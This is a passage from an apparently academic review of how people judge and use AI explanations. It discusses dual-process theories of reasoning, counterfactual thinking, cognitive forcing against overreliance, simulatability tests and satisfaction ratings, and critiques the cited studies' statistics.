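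Other psychologists think that both kinds of thinking run at the same time and people resolve any conflict between the results. Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016), in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, argue for a parallel account of belief bias, which is people's tendency to accept an argument because they believe its conclusion. If people judged explanations in parallel, they would check whether an explanation reproduces the output while considering what would have happened without the supposed cause. Counterfactual reasoning might finish later, but it could start before the other check was done.

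Some critics reject the division between two types of thinking altogether. Theorists often describe one type as fast, nonconscious, automatic and associative, and the other as slow, conscious, controlled and rule-based. Keren and Schul, whom Evans and Stanovich answer, object that these features do not reliably occur together. Four features with two values each allow 16 combinations, but a strict two-type theory allows only two. For example, an experienced chess player might choose a move quickly but also consciously and by applying a rule.

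Evans and Stanovich accept that the features often do not occur together, but they reply that only two of them define slow thinking. It depends on working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they use it, and it involves imagining possibilities while keeping them separate from what is true. They regard speed as only a typical feature and call it a fallacy to assume that all fast thinking is intuitive. Both have stopped using the labels System 1 and System 2, which Stanovich introduced in 1999, because the labels suggest that the brain contains exactly two systems.

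This definition fits the conjecture badly. Counterfactual reasoning counts as slow thinking because it involves imagining a possibility. But Evans and Stanovich also name mental simulation as a defining feature of slow thinking, whereas Liu and colleagues assign forward simulation to System 1. Someone who works through the loan rule for Applicant A has to keep the income, the debt and two thresholds in mind, which uses working memory. On these criteria, both steps of the conjecture are slow, unless the first step involves only glancing at two charts.

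### When people start to deliberate

In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) criticizes two assumptions in theories of fast and slow thinking. One is that each kind of thinking produces answers that the other cannot. The second concerns what makes a person switch from fast to slow thinking.

Two-response experiments test the first assumption. Participants must give a first answer very quickly and then have plenty of time to reconsider, as Dewey explains in a commentary on De Neys's article. If only slow thinking could solve the problems, most correct answers should first appear at the second stage. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reports that the vast majority of people who gave the analytical answer after rethinking had already given it the first time. Hurrying people, or giving them a memory task at the same time, made analytical answers only slightly less frequent.

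*Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* reaches a similar conclusion using base-rate problems, which set a description of a person against statistics about the group the person comes from. The results suggest that fast thinking can pick up the logical structure of such a problem, which does not fit the default-interventionist account.

These experiments used reasoning problems, and people may handle explanations of a model differently. But the experiments show that researchers can't infer how someone thought from the quality of their answer. Likewise, researchers can't infer how Liu and colleagues' participants thought from their preference for removals with higher counterfactual relevance.

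According to the screening conjecture, people switch to slow thinking when the quick check has found nothing wrong. In a default-interventionist theory, slow thinking can correct a fast answer, so one would expect it to start when something seems wrong. Suppose the bank tells A, "We refused you because you rent", and A knows several renters who have loans from the same bank. The mismatch gives A a reason to think further about what really mattered, but under the conjecture A would lose interest.

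Even if people deliberate after approving of an explanation, they may be looking for reasons to justify their approval rather than testing the explanation. Counterfactual reasoning would then follow approval, as conjectured, but the explanation's counterfactual relevance might have little effect on the verdict.

### Counterfactual thoughts that arise unprompted

Kahneman also did some of the early work on counterfactual thinking, and that work suggests it can be easy. He and Amos Tversky described a "simulation heuristic", in which people judge events partly by how easily they can imagine a different outcome. Someone who misses a train by one minute can easily imagine having caught it, and is likely to be more upset than someone who misses it by half an hour.

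Roese, whose review Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues (2017) cite in *Eye-tracking causality*, found that people think about alternatives when an outcome is bad, unexpected or nearly turned out differently. A refused loan can be all three, so an applicant may be thinking "if only I earned more" before reading any explanation. The participants in the 2021 graph study had no stake in how a network classified someone else's paper, so they had much less reason to think about alternatives unprompted. We may therefore learn little from their behaviour about people who receive a decision about themselves.

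In the experiment that Miller reports, Gerstenberg and colleagues used eye-tracking to look for counterfactual thinking as it happened. They recruited 40 people and analysed the 30 with the most complete recordings, ten for each of three questions. Everyone watched the same 18 clips, in which ball A collided with ball B and B then went through a gate or missed it. One group judged whether A had caused B to go through the gate or prevented it, and the researchers kept counterfactual wording out of this question. Another group judged whether B would have gone through if A had not been there. The third judged only what B did, for example whether it went through the middle of the gate.

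They then counted how many of the participants' eye movements before the collision landed near the path that B would have taken without A.

| Question | Eye movements towards B's path without A |
| --- | --- |
| Did A cause or prevent the outcome? | 23% |
| Would B have gone through without A? | 22% |
| What did B do? | 6% |

People asked to judge the cause looked along the path B would have taken as often as people asked about that path. They looked along it more when it was hard to tell where B would have gone. Gerstenberg and colleagues' model predicts causal judgments by comparing the real outcome with the imagined one, and it fitted people better the more of these counterfactual looks they made (r = 0.79). With only ten people in the group, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.95.

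The timing is some evidence against the claim that counterfactual reasoning comes second. Participants were already imagining B's path without A before the collision, when there was no outcome to explain yet. Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could call these looks predictions about a hypothetical future, but argue that people were gathering information they would need for the causal judgment. In their second analysis, which followed eye movements until B reached the gate or a wall, the first two groups also made more counterfactual looks than the third.

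The looks were spontaneous only in that nobody told the first group to imagine B's path. Participants knew their question in advance and saw each clip twice, so they had time to prepare. The third group's 6% also shows that people mostly don't imagine B's path when their question doesn't call for it. And people have practiced predicting where moving objects will go all their lives, whereas few have ever practiced predicting how a neural network would classify a paper with one citation fewer. The experiment shows that counterfactual thinking can come early, but perhaps only for familiar kinds of cause.

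Counterfactual thinking can also be quick when people hear a counterfactual sentence. According to *Imaginative Thought*, a review of how people reason about possibilities, someone who hears "if there had been roses in the shop then there would have been lilies" very rapidly thinks of two situations: the imagined shop with both flowers and the real shop with neither. The speaker supplies the counterfactual here, so the listener only has to understand it.

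Working out a counterfactual and stating the answer is harder than simulating alternatives implicitly. In *Eye-Tracking Uncovers Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying High Level Human Judgments*, an interview about the billiard-ball study, the researchers suggest that the ability to answer counterfactual questions correctly may develop much later than the ability to simulate alternatives implicitly. This distinction would reconcile the eye-tracking results with those of Lage and colleagues, whose participants had to give explicit answers about unfamiliar rules and found counterfactual questions harder than simulation questions. The claim that counterfactual reasoning takes effort is plausible for tasks like that one, but not for all counterfactual thought.

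Liu and colleagues' measure may also leave out the alternatives that people find easiest to imagine, because it covers only removals. In *Eye-Tracking the Production of Counterfactual Alternatives to Narrative Events in Autistic Adults*, participants saw pictures of mishaps, such as a balloon that burst on a tree because its owner was not paying attention. When asked how things could have gone differently, they more often added something to the story than removed something, and autistic and non-autistic adults did not differ in this.

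### Forcing people to think about AI advice

Researchers can test what deliberation does by making people do more of it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed a method from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgment at the moment of decision. A doctor might have to complete a checklist or pause before making a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues wanted to reduce overreliance, which means following an AI's advice when it is wrong.

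They analysed data from 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour, choosing each time from about ten options. A simulated AI gave advice and was right 75% of the time. Whenever it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing the second highest.

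There were six conditions:

- No AI: participants decided alone.
- Explanation: they immediately saw the ingredients the AI had recognised and its top four replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each.
- Uncertainty: they saw the same explanation, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure.
- On demand: they saw the advice and explanation only if they clicked a button.
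- Update: they made a decision first, then saw the advice and explanation and could change their minds.
- Wait: they waited 30 seconds for the advice and explanation.

The last three are the forcing conditions. Each participant answered 12 scored questions under each of two conditions, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12. The next table gives the results for those questions, with the explanation and uncertainty conditions combined as "simple explanations".

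| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Simple explanations | Forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Removed another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| Made the best choice on both steps | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing significantly reduced people's overreliance on the AI when they chose which ingredient to remove, and they mostly replaced the AI's error with the right answer. But they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

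Over all questions, forcing did not differ significantly from simple explanations. People removed the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing, 56% with simple explanations and 42% with no AI. Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, but the published averages imply that it lowered success when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%. People who deliberated more seem to have rejected some good advice as well as bad.

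### What people thought about

Buçinca and colleagues expected forcing to make people engage with the explanations, but their results do not show that it did. Participants in the update condition worked out an answer before they saw the AI's, and those in the on-demand condition could ignore the AI. People with no AI found the right ingredient in about half of these meals, so participants could have improved just by looking harder at the picture. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, which makes it hard to tell what caused the improvement.

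The difficulty ratings also give reason to doubt that forcing moved people from effortless to effortful thinking. One would expect that shift to make the task feel harder, but on a five-point scale, participants rated its difficulty at 2.84 with forcing, 2.86 with simple explanations and 3.66 without AI. They may have thought more without noticing the effort, or perhaps only a few questions made them think.

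Buçinca and colleagues also suggest a different quick step from the one in the screening conjecture. They propose that people seldom evaluate explanations one at a time, and instead form a general view of how competent the AI is and use it to decide whether to follow its advice. Some earlier studies found that people treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. On this view, someone might accept an explanation with low simulatability because the system has been right before, without ever checking whether the explanation leads to the output.

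### Who gains from deliberation and who likes it

According to the paper's abstract, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence is mainly a set of correlations showing that people who trusted and liked a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. That would happen under any design, because people who trust an AI tend to follow it.

The drawbacks of forcing were smaller in the direct comparison. Average trust was 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 with simple explanations, and average preference was 3.62 and 3.78 respectively. Neither difference was significant, but participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64).

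Buçinca and colleagues also compared people by need for cognition, a trait reflecting how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They measured it with four questions and divided participants at the median.

| | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient to remove | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
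| Made the best choice on both steps when the AI was wrong | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |
| Trust in the AI | 3.89 → 3.56 | 3.93 → 3.93 |
| Preference for the system | 3.75 → 3.44 | 3.73 → 3.86 |

In each pair, the first figure is for simple explanations and the second is for forcing. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helped people with a high need for cognition and could widen the gap between them and people with a low need. But the two groups made similar gains in choosing which ingredient to remove, at 21 and 17 percentage points, and both gains were significant. The case for unequal benefits rests largely on the stricter measure, where the gains were 9 and 3 points. Only the 9-point gain was significant, but that does not establish that the groups differed. Judging by the published standard errors, the six-point difference between the gains is only about one and a half standard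 errors, which could easily be chance.

When given simple explanations, people who enjoy thinking followed the AI's wrong choice more often than the others did. This is surprising if overreliance comes from an unwillingness to think. Part of the reason is that the others more often picked a wrong ingredient different from the AI's, which does not count as following it. The people who enjoy thinking also trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than simple explanations, even though those designs require thought.

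### The cost of checking

People may skip a check because it isn't worth making. Checking an AI's advice pays off when

p × q × v > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, q is the chance that a check would find and correct the error, v is the value of a right answer and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a right answer is worth $1, the AI is wrong a quarter of the time and a check corrects half of its errors. A check is then worth 12.5 cents on average. If it takes 30 seconds and the person values their time at $10 an hour, it costs about 8 cents, so the person should check. If the AI were wrong only a tenth of the time, the check would be worth 5 cents and the person would do better to follow the advice unread.

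The meal experiment gave participants little financial reason to check. They received $2.50 for about 15 minutes of work, and the best performer in each of three batches got another $3. The bonuses averaged about 3.5 cents per person across the 260 people recruited. Some participants will have wanted to do well anyway, but frequent overreliance under these conditions need not mean that people are unable to think more slowly.

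The same reasoning leads to another interpretation of the wait condition. Participants must wait 30 seconds whether or not they think, so thinking during the delay takes no extra time.

Explanations affect q and c. A good explanation here makes errors easy to find. People have little reason to read one that takes as long to check as the task itself. In the meal experiment, the AI's errors came from a missing ingredient, so participants could have found them by comparing the AI's ingredient list with the picture. The carbohydrate and flavour figures, which made up much of the explanation, did not help them do this.

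People may also screen, or do the opposite, depending on whether further thought is worth the effort. Someone who only has to accept or reject an explanation can reject it once they see that it does not reproduce the output, and they gain nothing by going on to think about causes. But a loan applicant who has to decide what to do next still needs to know what would change the decision, so a failed first check is a reason to keep thinking. The participants in the graph study were closer to the first situation, so even a successful replication might not apply to people who have to act on a decision.

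### Varying deliberation together with the two measures

Buçinca and colleagues varied how much people deliberated, but the explanations had the same content in all five conditions with an AI, apart from the confidence message. Participants never had to predict the AI's advice or consider what would have changed it, so the experiment cannot show whether extra thought makes people care more about counterfactual relevance, or whether simulatability determines when they think.

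*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared six styles of explanation, including counterfactual ones, in written scenarios such as a refused loan. Contrastive explanations were not generally the most preferred or the easiest to understand, and people's judgments varied with their cognitive load and engagement. This suggests deliberation affects how people value counterfactuals, but a link between load and ratings does not show which causes the other.

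An experiment could combine the two approaches by giving people explanations with high or low simulatability and high or low counterfactual relevance, and having half of the participants consider what would have happened without the named cause. In the earlier example of screening, high relevance raised ratings by 0.2 points on average when simulatability was low and 0.9 points when it was high. Suppose also that high relevance adds a full point when participants have to consider what would have happened without the cause. The table compares this example with two alternatives, one in which people skip counterfactual reasoning half the time regardless of simulatability, and one in which they always do it but give it little weight when simulatability is low.

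| How people judge explanations | Effect of relevance, low simulatability | Effect of relevance, high simulatability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They screen by simulatability | 0.2 → 1.0 | 0.9 → 1.0 |
| They skip counterfactuals at random | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 |
| They consider both but weight them differently | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 0.9 |

Each cell gives the effect in rating points, first without forcing and then with it. If people screen explanations, forcing should matter most for the ones they would otherwise have dismissed. Forcing would also distinguish the first and third rows, which start from the same ratings.

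A simple delay would be a poor forcing technique here, because people might spend it repeating the first check. Buçinca and colleagues mention another technique from earlier work, asking people to explicitly rule out an alternative. For an explanation, this would mean asking whether the model would have given the same output without the named cause.

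## Prediction tests compared with people's ratings of explanations

Researchers studying screening need to know whether an explanation has passed a person's first check, and the easiest way to find out is to ask for a rating. Liu and colleagues did this in the graph study, where nobody had to predict an output. But someone can rate an explanation 5 out of 5 and still be unable to predict what the model will do next. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal collected ratings and predictions from the same people, so their 2020 experiment gives some idea of how far the two agree.

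### Predicting a model before and after an explanation

The participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one computer science or statistics course. They worked with neural networks that either classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, or used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

The forward simulation test had four steps:

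1. Participants studied 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. Without looking back at the examples, they predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, now with an explanation of each output.
4. Again without looking back, they predicted the outputs for the same new inputs.

The simulatability gain is the increase in accuracy from step 2 to step 4. Participants never saw explanations of the inputs they were tested on, because several methods would have given away the answer. A LIME explanation, for example, includes an estimate of the model's output. Participants therefore had to remember what they had learned, and some said this was difficult. A low gain might mean that an explanation was hard to remember rather than uninformative.

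In the counterfactual simulation test, participants saw an input, its correct answer, the model's output and an altered version of the input. They predicted the output for the altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. The explanation could stay in view here because it did not concern the altered input. A program altered the inputs by replacing a few words with similar ones or changing up to three entries in the table.

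Hase and Bansal also had to prevent people from scoring well by ignoring the model. The film-review network was right about 81% of the time, so someone who always gave the correct answer would match its output equally often. They therefore chose inputs so that the network was right on half of them, which lowers this strategy's score to 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the alterations changed the output, so always answering "no change" would also score 50%.

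Practice could account for some of any improvement, because participants saw the same questions twice and no group repeated the test without explanations. The researchers therefore go a little too far when they attribute any improvement to the explanations alone.

### What the five methods achieved

The experiment compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME listed five words or table entries, with weights for how far each pushed the output in either direction.
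- Anchor gave a short rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model nearly always produces the same output.
- Prototype showed the most similar known case and the features that mattered for the match. These explanations came from a separate model that classifies by similarity.
- Decision Boundary showed a series of edits that ended in the opposite output, which makes it a counterfactual explanation.
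- Composite combined all four.

After excluding three people, Hase and Bansal had 39 fully or partly completed tests, ten of them from people who came back to be tested on a different method and dataset. These tests gave 2,166 pairs of predictions. The next table shows the gains in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. Each prediction counts towards two columns, one for the type of data and one for the type of test.

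| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
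| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 gains were significant, LIME's on tabular data (p = 0.014) and Prototype's in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Chance alone would produce one significant result in 20 on average, and neither of these would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. The paper also reports that LIME improved both forward and counterfactual simulation on tabular data, but the published figure combines the two tests, so LIME might have helped with only one.

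The other methods may have helped too, since most of the intervals are wide enough to include both a gain of ten points and a small loss. The figures are mainly of historical interest because they describe methods from 2020 or earlier on small networks, but the before-and-after design is still in use. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies it to explanations that language models give of their own behaviour.

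One of the failures shows that a reader sometimes needs to know a factor's counterfactual relevance to simulate the model. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and "human" with "devoid", among other changes, and the output became negative. After people had seen explanations, only 7 of their 13 predictions were right. Anchor's condition for a positive output was the word "bittersweet", but a rule about reviews that contain a word doesn't cover reviews without it. Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to distinguish sufficient factors from necessary ones.

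### Did people know which explanations helped?

Participants also answered "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a scale from 1 to 7. On tabular data, LIME had the highest average rating (5.4) and the largest gain. But Composite had the second-highest rating (5.1) with almost no gain, and Prototype had the lowest rating on tabular data (4.2) despite having the best overall result in the counterfactual test.

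A more direct check is whether people who rated an explanation highly then predicted correctly with it. In the counterfactual test, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points on text, and between −2.6 and 5.3 on tabular data. Both intervals include zero, so there is no evidence that ratings predicted success. But both also include 5 percentage points. If accuracy rose by that much with each rating point, people would be about 15 points more accurate with an explanation they rated 6 than with one they rated 3, and ratings would be quite useful. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that their results do not rule out a relationship.

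The rating and the prediction also concerned different outputs, since people rated how well an explanation accounted for the original output and then predicted the output for an altered input. Someone could reasonably give the "bittersweet" rule a 6 for the original review without knowing what the model would do with the altered one.

Two later studies compared useful explanations with placebic ones, which look like explanations but give no useful information. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), useful explanations led to better performance, but people were equally satisfied with both kinds. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) likewise reports that useful explanations significantly improved people's scores, but their survey answers did not differ significantly, even from those of people who received no explanation.

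### Saliency maps and blurred images

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced a model's output. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested whether such maps help people with experience in machine learning. The model detected whether a picture contained a train or bus. Participants saw a picture, the model's output for it, and a copy of the picture with a large blurred rectangle, and predicted whether the blur would change the output. They studied 32 examples before answering 12 questions.

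Some participants saw maps from either SmoothGrad or GradCAM, two established methods. Others saw an "oracle" map, which the researchers generated from simple rules to estimate the most a map could help. It highlighted the vehicle when the model detected one and randomly scattered points when it did not.

| Map | Accuracy with maps on examples only | Accuracy with maps on examples and questions |
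| --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 65.3% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM | 63.1% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | 54.2% | 68.1% |

People without maps scored 56.9%, and none of the other six groups scored significantly differently. But the study divided 43 people among seven groups, or only about six per group. Judging by the published intervals, a group with maps would have needed to score roughly 21 points higher to meet the study's threshold for significance. The study could easily have missed a gain as large as LIME's on tabular data.

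Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe how the model worked, and they report that explanations made these descriptions more accurate. This was true only of the oracle maps in a separate task, in which participants chose the better of two models. There, 42% of people with oracle maps described an important difference between the models, compared with 17% of people without maps. In the blurring task, the maps seem to have distracted people from the simple pattern that blurring did not change the output when the model had not detected a vehicle. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this, but only about three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or GradCAM maps did.

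But the people without maps don't seem to have used the pattern much. If the model detected no vehicle in about half of the pictures, someone who applied the pattern to those and guessed on the rest would score around 75%, well above the group's 56.9%. They may have worked out the pattern only when they had to describe the model. Either way, a person's good description of a model is weak evidence that they can predict what it will do.

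*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that saliency maps significantly improved people's predictions of an image classifier's output, though only to 60.7% accuracy. People's confidence in their answers didn't change, so a survey of confidence would have missed the benefit.

### Preferences that reverse with the task

Being able to predict a model may not be what its users need. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared a prediction test with a task in which people made their own decisions. Both tasks used pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time.

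In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Each of these people saw two kinds of explanation: pictures of four meals that the AI considered similar, and a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

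| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction: matched the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Prediction: average trust, 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Prediction: preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
| Decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Decision: average trust, 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision: preferred this version | 37% | 63% |

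People who had to predict the AI's decisions preferred explanations that showed similar meals, while people who made their own decisions preferred ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues found the same main results when they repeated both experiments. They suspect that the prediction task forced people to study the explanations, which led them to favour the kind that took less thought. People who made their own decisions could accept the AI's advice without examining the ingredient list.

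The accuracy results are weaker evidence against prediction tests than the paper's title suggests. The test did not use Hase and Bansal's balancing, so someone who ignored the explanation and answered from the true fat content would have matched the AI 75% of the time, more often than the participants did. A balanced test might have shown a difference between the two kinds of explanation.

In the decision experiment, people were almost as accurate overall with the ingredient lists they preferred (about 73%) as with similar meals (about 74%). They caught fewer of the AI's errors with the lists, but the AI was usually right. The preference would matter more in a setting such as medicine, where missing one error can do serious harm.

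### Simulatability as something people report

Some researchers treat simulatability as a feeling that a questionnaire can measure. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) developed such a questionnaire at Georgia Tech in a study of 286 people, reported in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, with suggestions from a virtual agent. Each group saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none, and participants then rated 30 statements about the explanations.

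A statistical analysis of the ratings sorted 14 of the statements into three groups, which the researchers interpret as transparency, usability and simulatability. For one simulatability statement, participants rated whether they could retrace the agent's steps to its answer. Ratings within this group were fairly consistent (a reliability of 0.81 out of a maximum of 1), but that shows only that the statements measure something in common, which could be confidence. Participants did not have to repeat the agent's steps or predict its next suggestion.

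The study also had no model for participants to simulate. Silva and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves and chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong. Participants who strongly agreed that they could follow the agent's decision-making step by step were therefore mistaken.

Scores on the full questionnaire correlated at 0.56 with trust in the agent but only at 0.15 with the number of questions people got right. Even the smaller correlation may have little to do with understanding, because the agent was right on nine of the 14 main questions, so people who liked its explanations and followed its advice more often would have scored better. The researchers say the 14-statement version is not yet validated.

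Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a newer questionnaire that is more directly about prediction, with six statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give". They tested it on two groups of 200 people. The second group worked with a classifier of positive and negative text. Their questionnaire scores helped to predict how often they were right about the system's behaviour, but higher trust went with less accurate predictions. Ratings may therefore be more informative when the question is close to the ability researchers care about.

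Explanations changed how predictable people found the system but not how well they predicted it. Making the system more random worsened their predictions but did not make it seem less predictable to them.

Whether ratings match prediction accuracy may also depend on the quality of the explanation. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave 200 people graphs of data over time and highlighted the section on which a simulated AI had supposedly based its decision. Because they had built the AI, they could vary the overlap between the highlighted section and the true one from 100% down to 55%. People's ratings correlated with their accuracy at predicting the AI only when the overlap was 100%. Ratings are therefore hard to rely on, because users of a real system usually can't tell whether its explanations are fully correct. Some participants also predicted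 the AI accurately but described the wrong pattern, like a reader of the housing explanation who predicts most refusals for the wrong reason.

### Why it still matters what people accept

A study of whether people accept explanations can show which ones they think reproduce a model's output and how much this affects their verdict, but not whether the explanations they accept help them predict the model. Even if Liu and colleagues' results held up in a larger study, they would support only a claim about how people perceive explanations.

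The best argument for collecting people's ratings is that an explanation does no good if people ignore it. Buçinca and colleagues concede that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI and its explanations. Schuff and colleagues draw a parallel with teaching, citing a study in which students in classes with active exercises learned more than students in lectures but felt that they had learned less. That feeling could put students off a method that was working, and measuring only their learning would not have revealed it.

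A simple calculation shows how acceptance and usefulness combine. If people who ignore an explanation predict as well as they would have without it, then

average gain = share of people who use the explanation × gain among those who use it

| Explanation | Share who use it | Gain among users | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informative but off-putting | 30% | 12 points | 3.6 points |
| Less informative but appealing | 90% | 5 points | 4.5 points |
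| Appealing but misleading | 90% | −5 points | −4.5 points |

The figures are invented. The off-putting explanation would score highest on a prediction test that makes everyone read the explanations, even though the less informative one helps more in practice. An acceptance study could not distinguish the two appealing explanations, one of which makes people worse at predicting the model. To estimate the average gain, researchers could let people choose whether to open an explanation and then test everyone's predictions, including those of people who left it closed.

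The screening conjecture also depends on perception, because people never see an explanation's computed simulatability and must screen it by how well it seems to reproduce the output. If that impression is as weakly related to prediction as the sense of predictability that Schuff and colleagues measured, people could reject explanations that would have helped them and think carefully about ones that don't help.

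## What people value in counterfactual explanations

The counterfactual explanation "With an income above 40 you would have had the loan" names a change that would reverse Applicant A's refusal. If people value counterfactual explanations for naming such a change, any explanation that does so should satisfy them. Researchers who design these explanations have seldom checked whether it does. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review in which only 21% of 117 papers on the subject included any user testing.

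### Two changes with the same effect

An example from *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) shows why reversing the model's decision may not be enough. A university has rejected a 21-year-old who has a B average and works 20 hours a week. One explanation is that she would get in with an A average, and another is that she would get in if she worked 80 hours a week. If the model would accept her after either change, a score that depends only on the output would rate the explanations equally, even though few students could work 80 hours a week.

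Explanations that reverse the output can also differ in how complete they are and how easy they are to follow. For a rejected applicant, "raise your grades" is less complete than "raise your average from B to A", because it leaves out how much she must improve. A list of ten small changes to her application might also get her admitted, but it would be harder to follow.

Domnich, Välja and colleagues had 206 people each rate the same 30 counterfactual scenarios online. Participants rated overall satisfaction and six other qualities from 1 to 6, and complexity from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex). The researchers excluded ten people for careless answers. To create the scenarios, they started from the output of explanation algorithms on standard datasets about income and diabetes, then altered some to get good and bad examples of most qualities. A bad example might recommend a lower age or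 less education.

One scenario describes a 31-year-old with a glucose level of 173, an insulin level of 160 and an increased risk of diabetes. The recommended changes for avoiding the risk are to lower glucose to 130 and raise insulin to 181. The scenario gives the normal range for insulin as 16 to 166, so a careful reader would notice that the recommended insulin level is above normal.

Every scenario named changes that would supposedly lead to a better outcome, yet average satisfaction ranged from 1.4 to 5.2, so naming such a change is not enough to satisfy people. The range is weak evidence about ordinary algorithms, because the researchers made some explanations bad on purpose. Because of these alterations, some of the suggested changes may not reverse any model's output.

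### Which qualities predict satisfaction

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) used the 196 remaining people's ratings to predict satisfaction from the other seven qualities. Each coefficient in the table is the expected rise in satisfaction when one rating goes up by a point and the others stay the same.

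| Quality | What participants judged | Coefficient | Coefficient without trust and feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | Whether the changes would bring about the outcome | 0.362 | – |
| Feasibility | Whether the changes are realistic | 0.358 | – |
| Completeness | Whether the explanation is sufficient | 0.170 | 0.413 |
| Complexity | Whether it is too simple or too complex | 0.080 | 0.096 |
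| Consistency | Whether its parts fit together | 0.067 | 0.322 |
| Fairness | Whether it avoids bias and sensitive features | 0.017 | 0.182 |
| Understandability | Whether the wording is clear | −0.069 | −0.082 |

An explanation rated three points lower on feasibility is therefore rated about one point lower on satisfaction. The seven ratings accounted for 76% of the variation in satisfaction, and for about 72% on scenarios left out when fitting the model. Without trust and feasibility, the other five accounted for 58%, and completeness was the strongest predictor.

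The coefficients may understate how much the weakest predictors matter. Fairness was not quite significant (p = 0.056), but every scenario that people rated as unfair also got low satisfaction ratings, so correlated qualities may have absorbed its effect. The researchers avoided bad wording in all 30 scenarios, and none averaged below 3.9 on understandability, so the study can't show how people react to an explanation they don't understand. The complexity coefficient is hard to interpret because the ideal is in the middle of that scale, and a straight line can't represent a preference for the middle.

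The fit is good partly because the questions overlap. Domnich and colleagues defined overall satisfaction as how effectively the scenario explains how to reach a different outcome. Someone who doubts that the changes would work can hardly say that the explanation does this well, so the trust and satisfaction questions measure nearly the same thing. Some people also rate everything generously, which makes the ratings of all the qualities correlate. Holding out whole scenarios for testing doesn't remove this effect, because the same people rated both those scenarios and the ones used to fit the model.

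Domnich and colleagues also report that people's rating patterns varied with their experience of machine learning (p = 0.03) and medicine (p = 0.016). However, they tested six background characteristics, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests.

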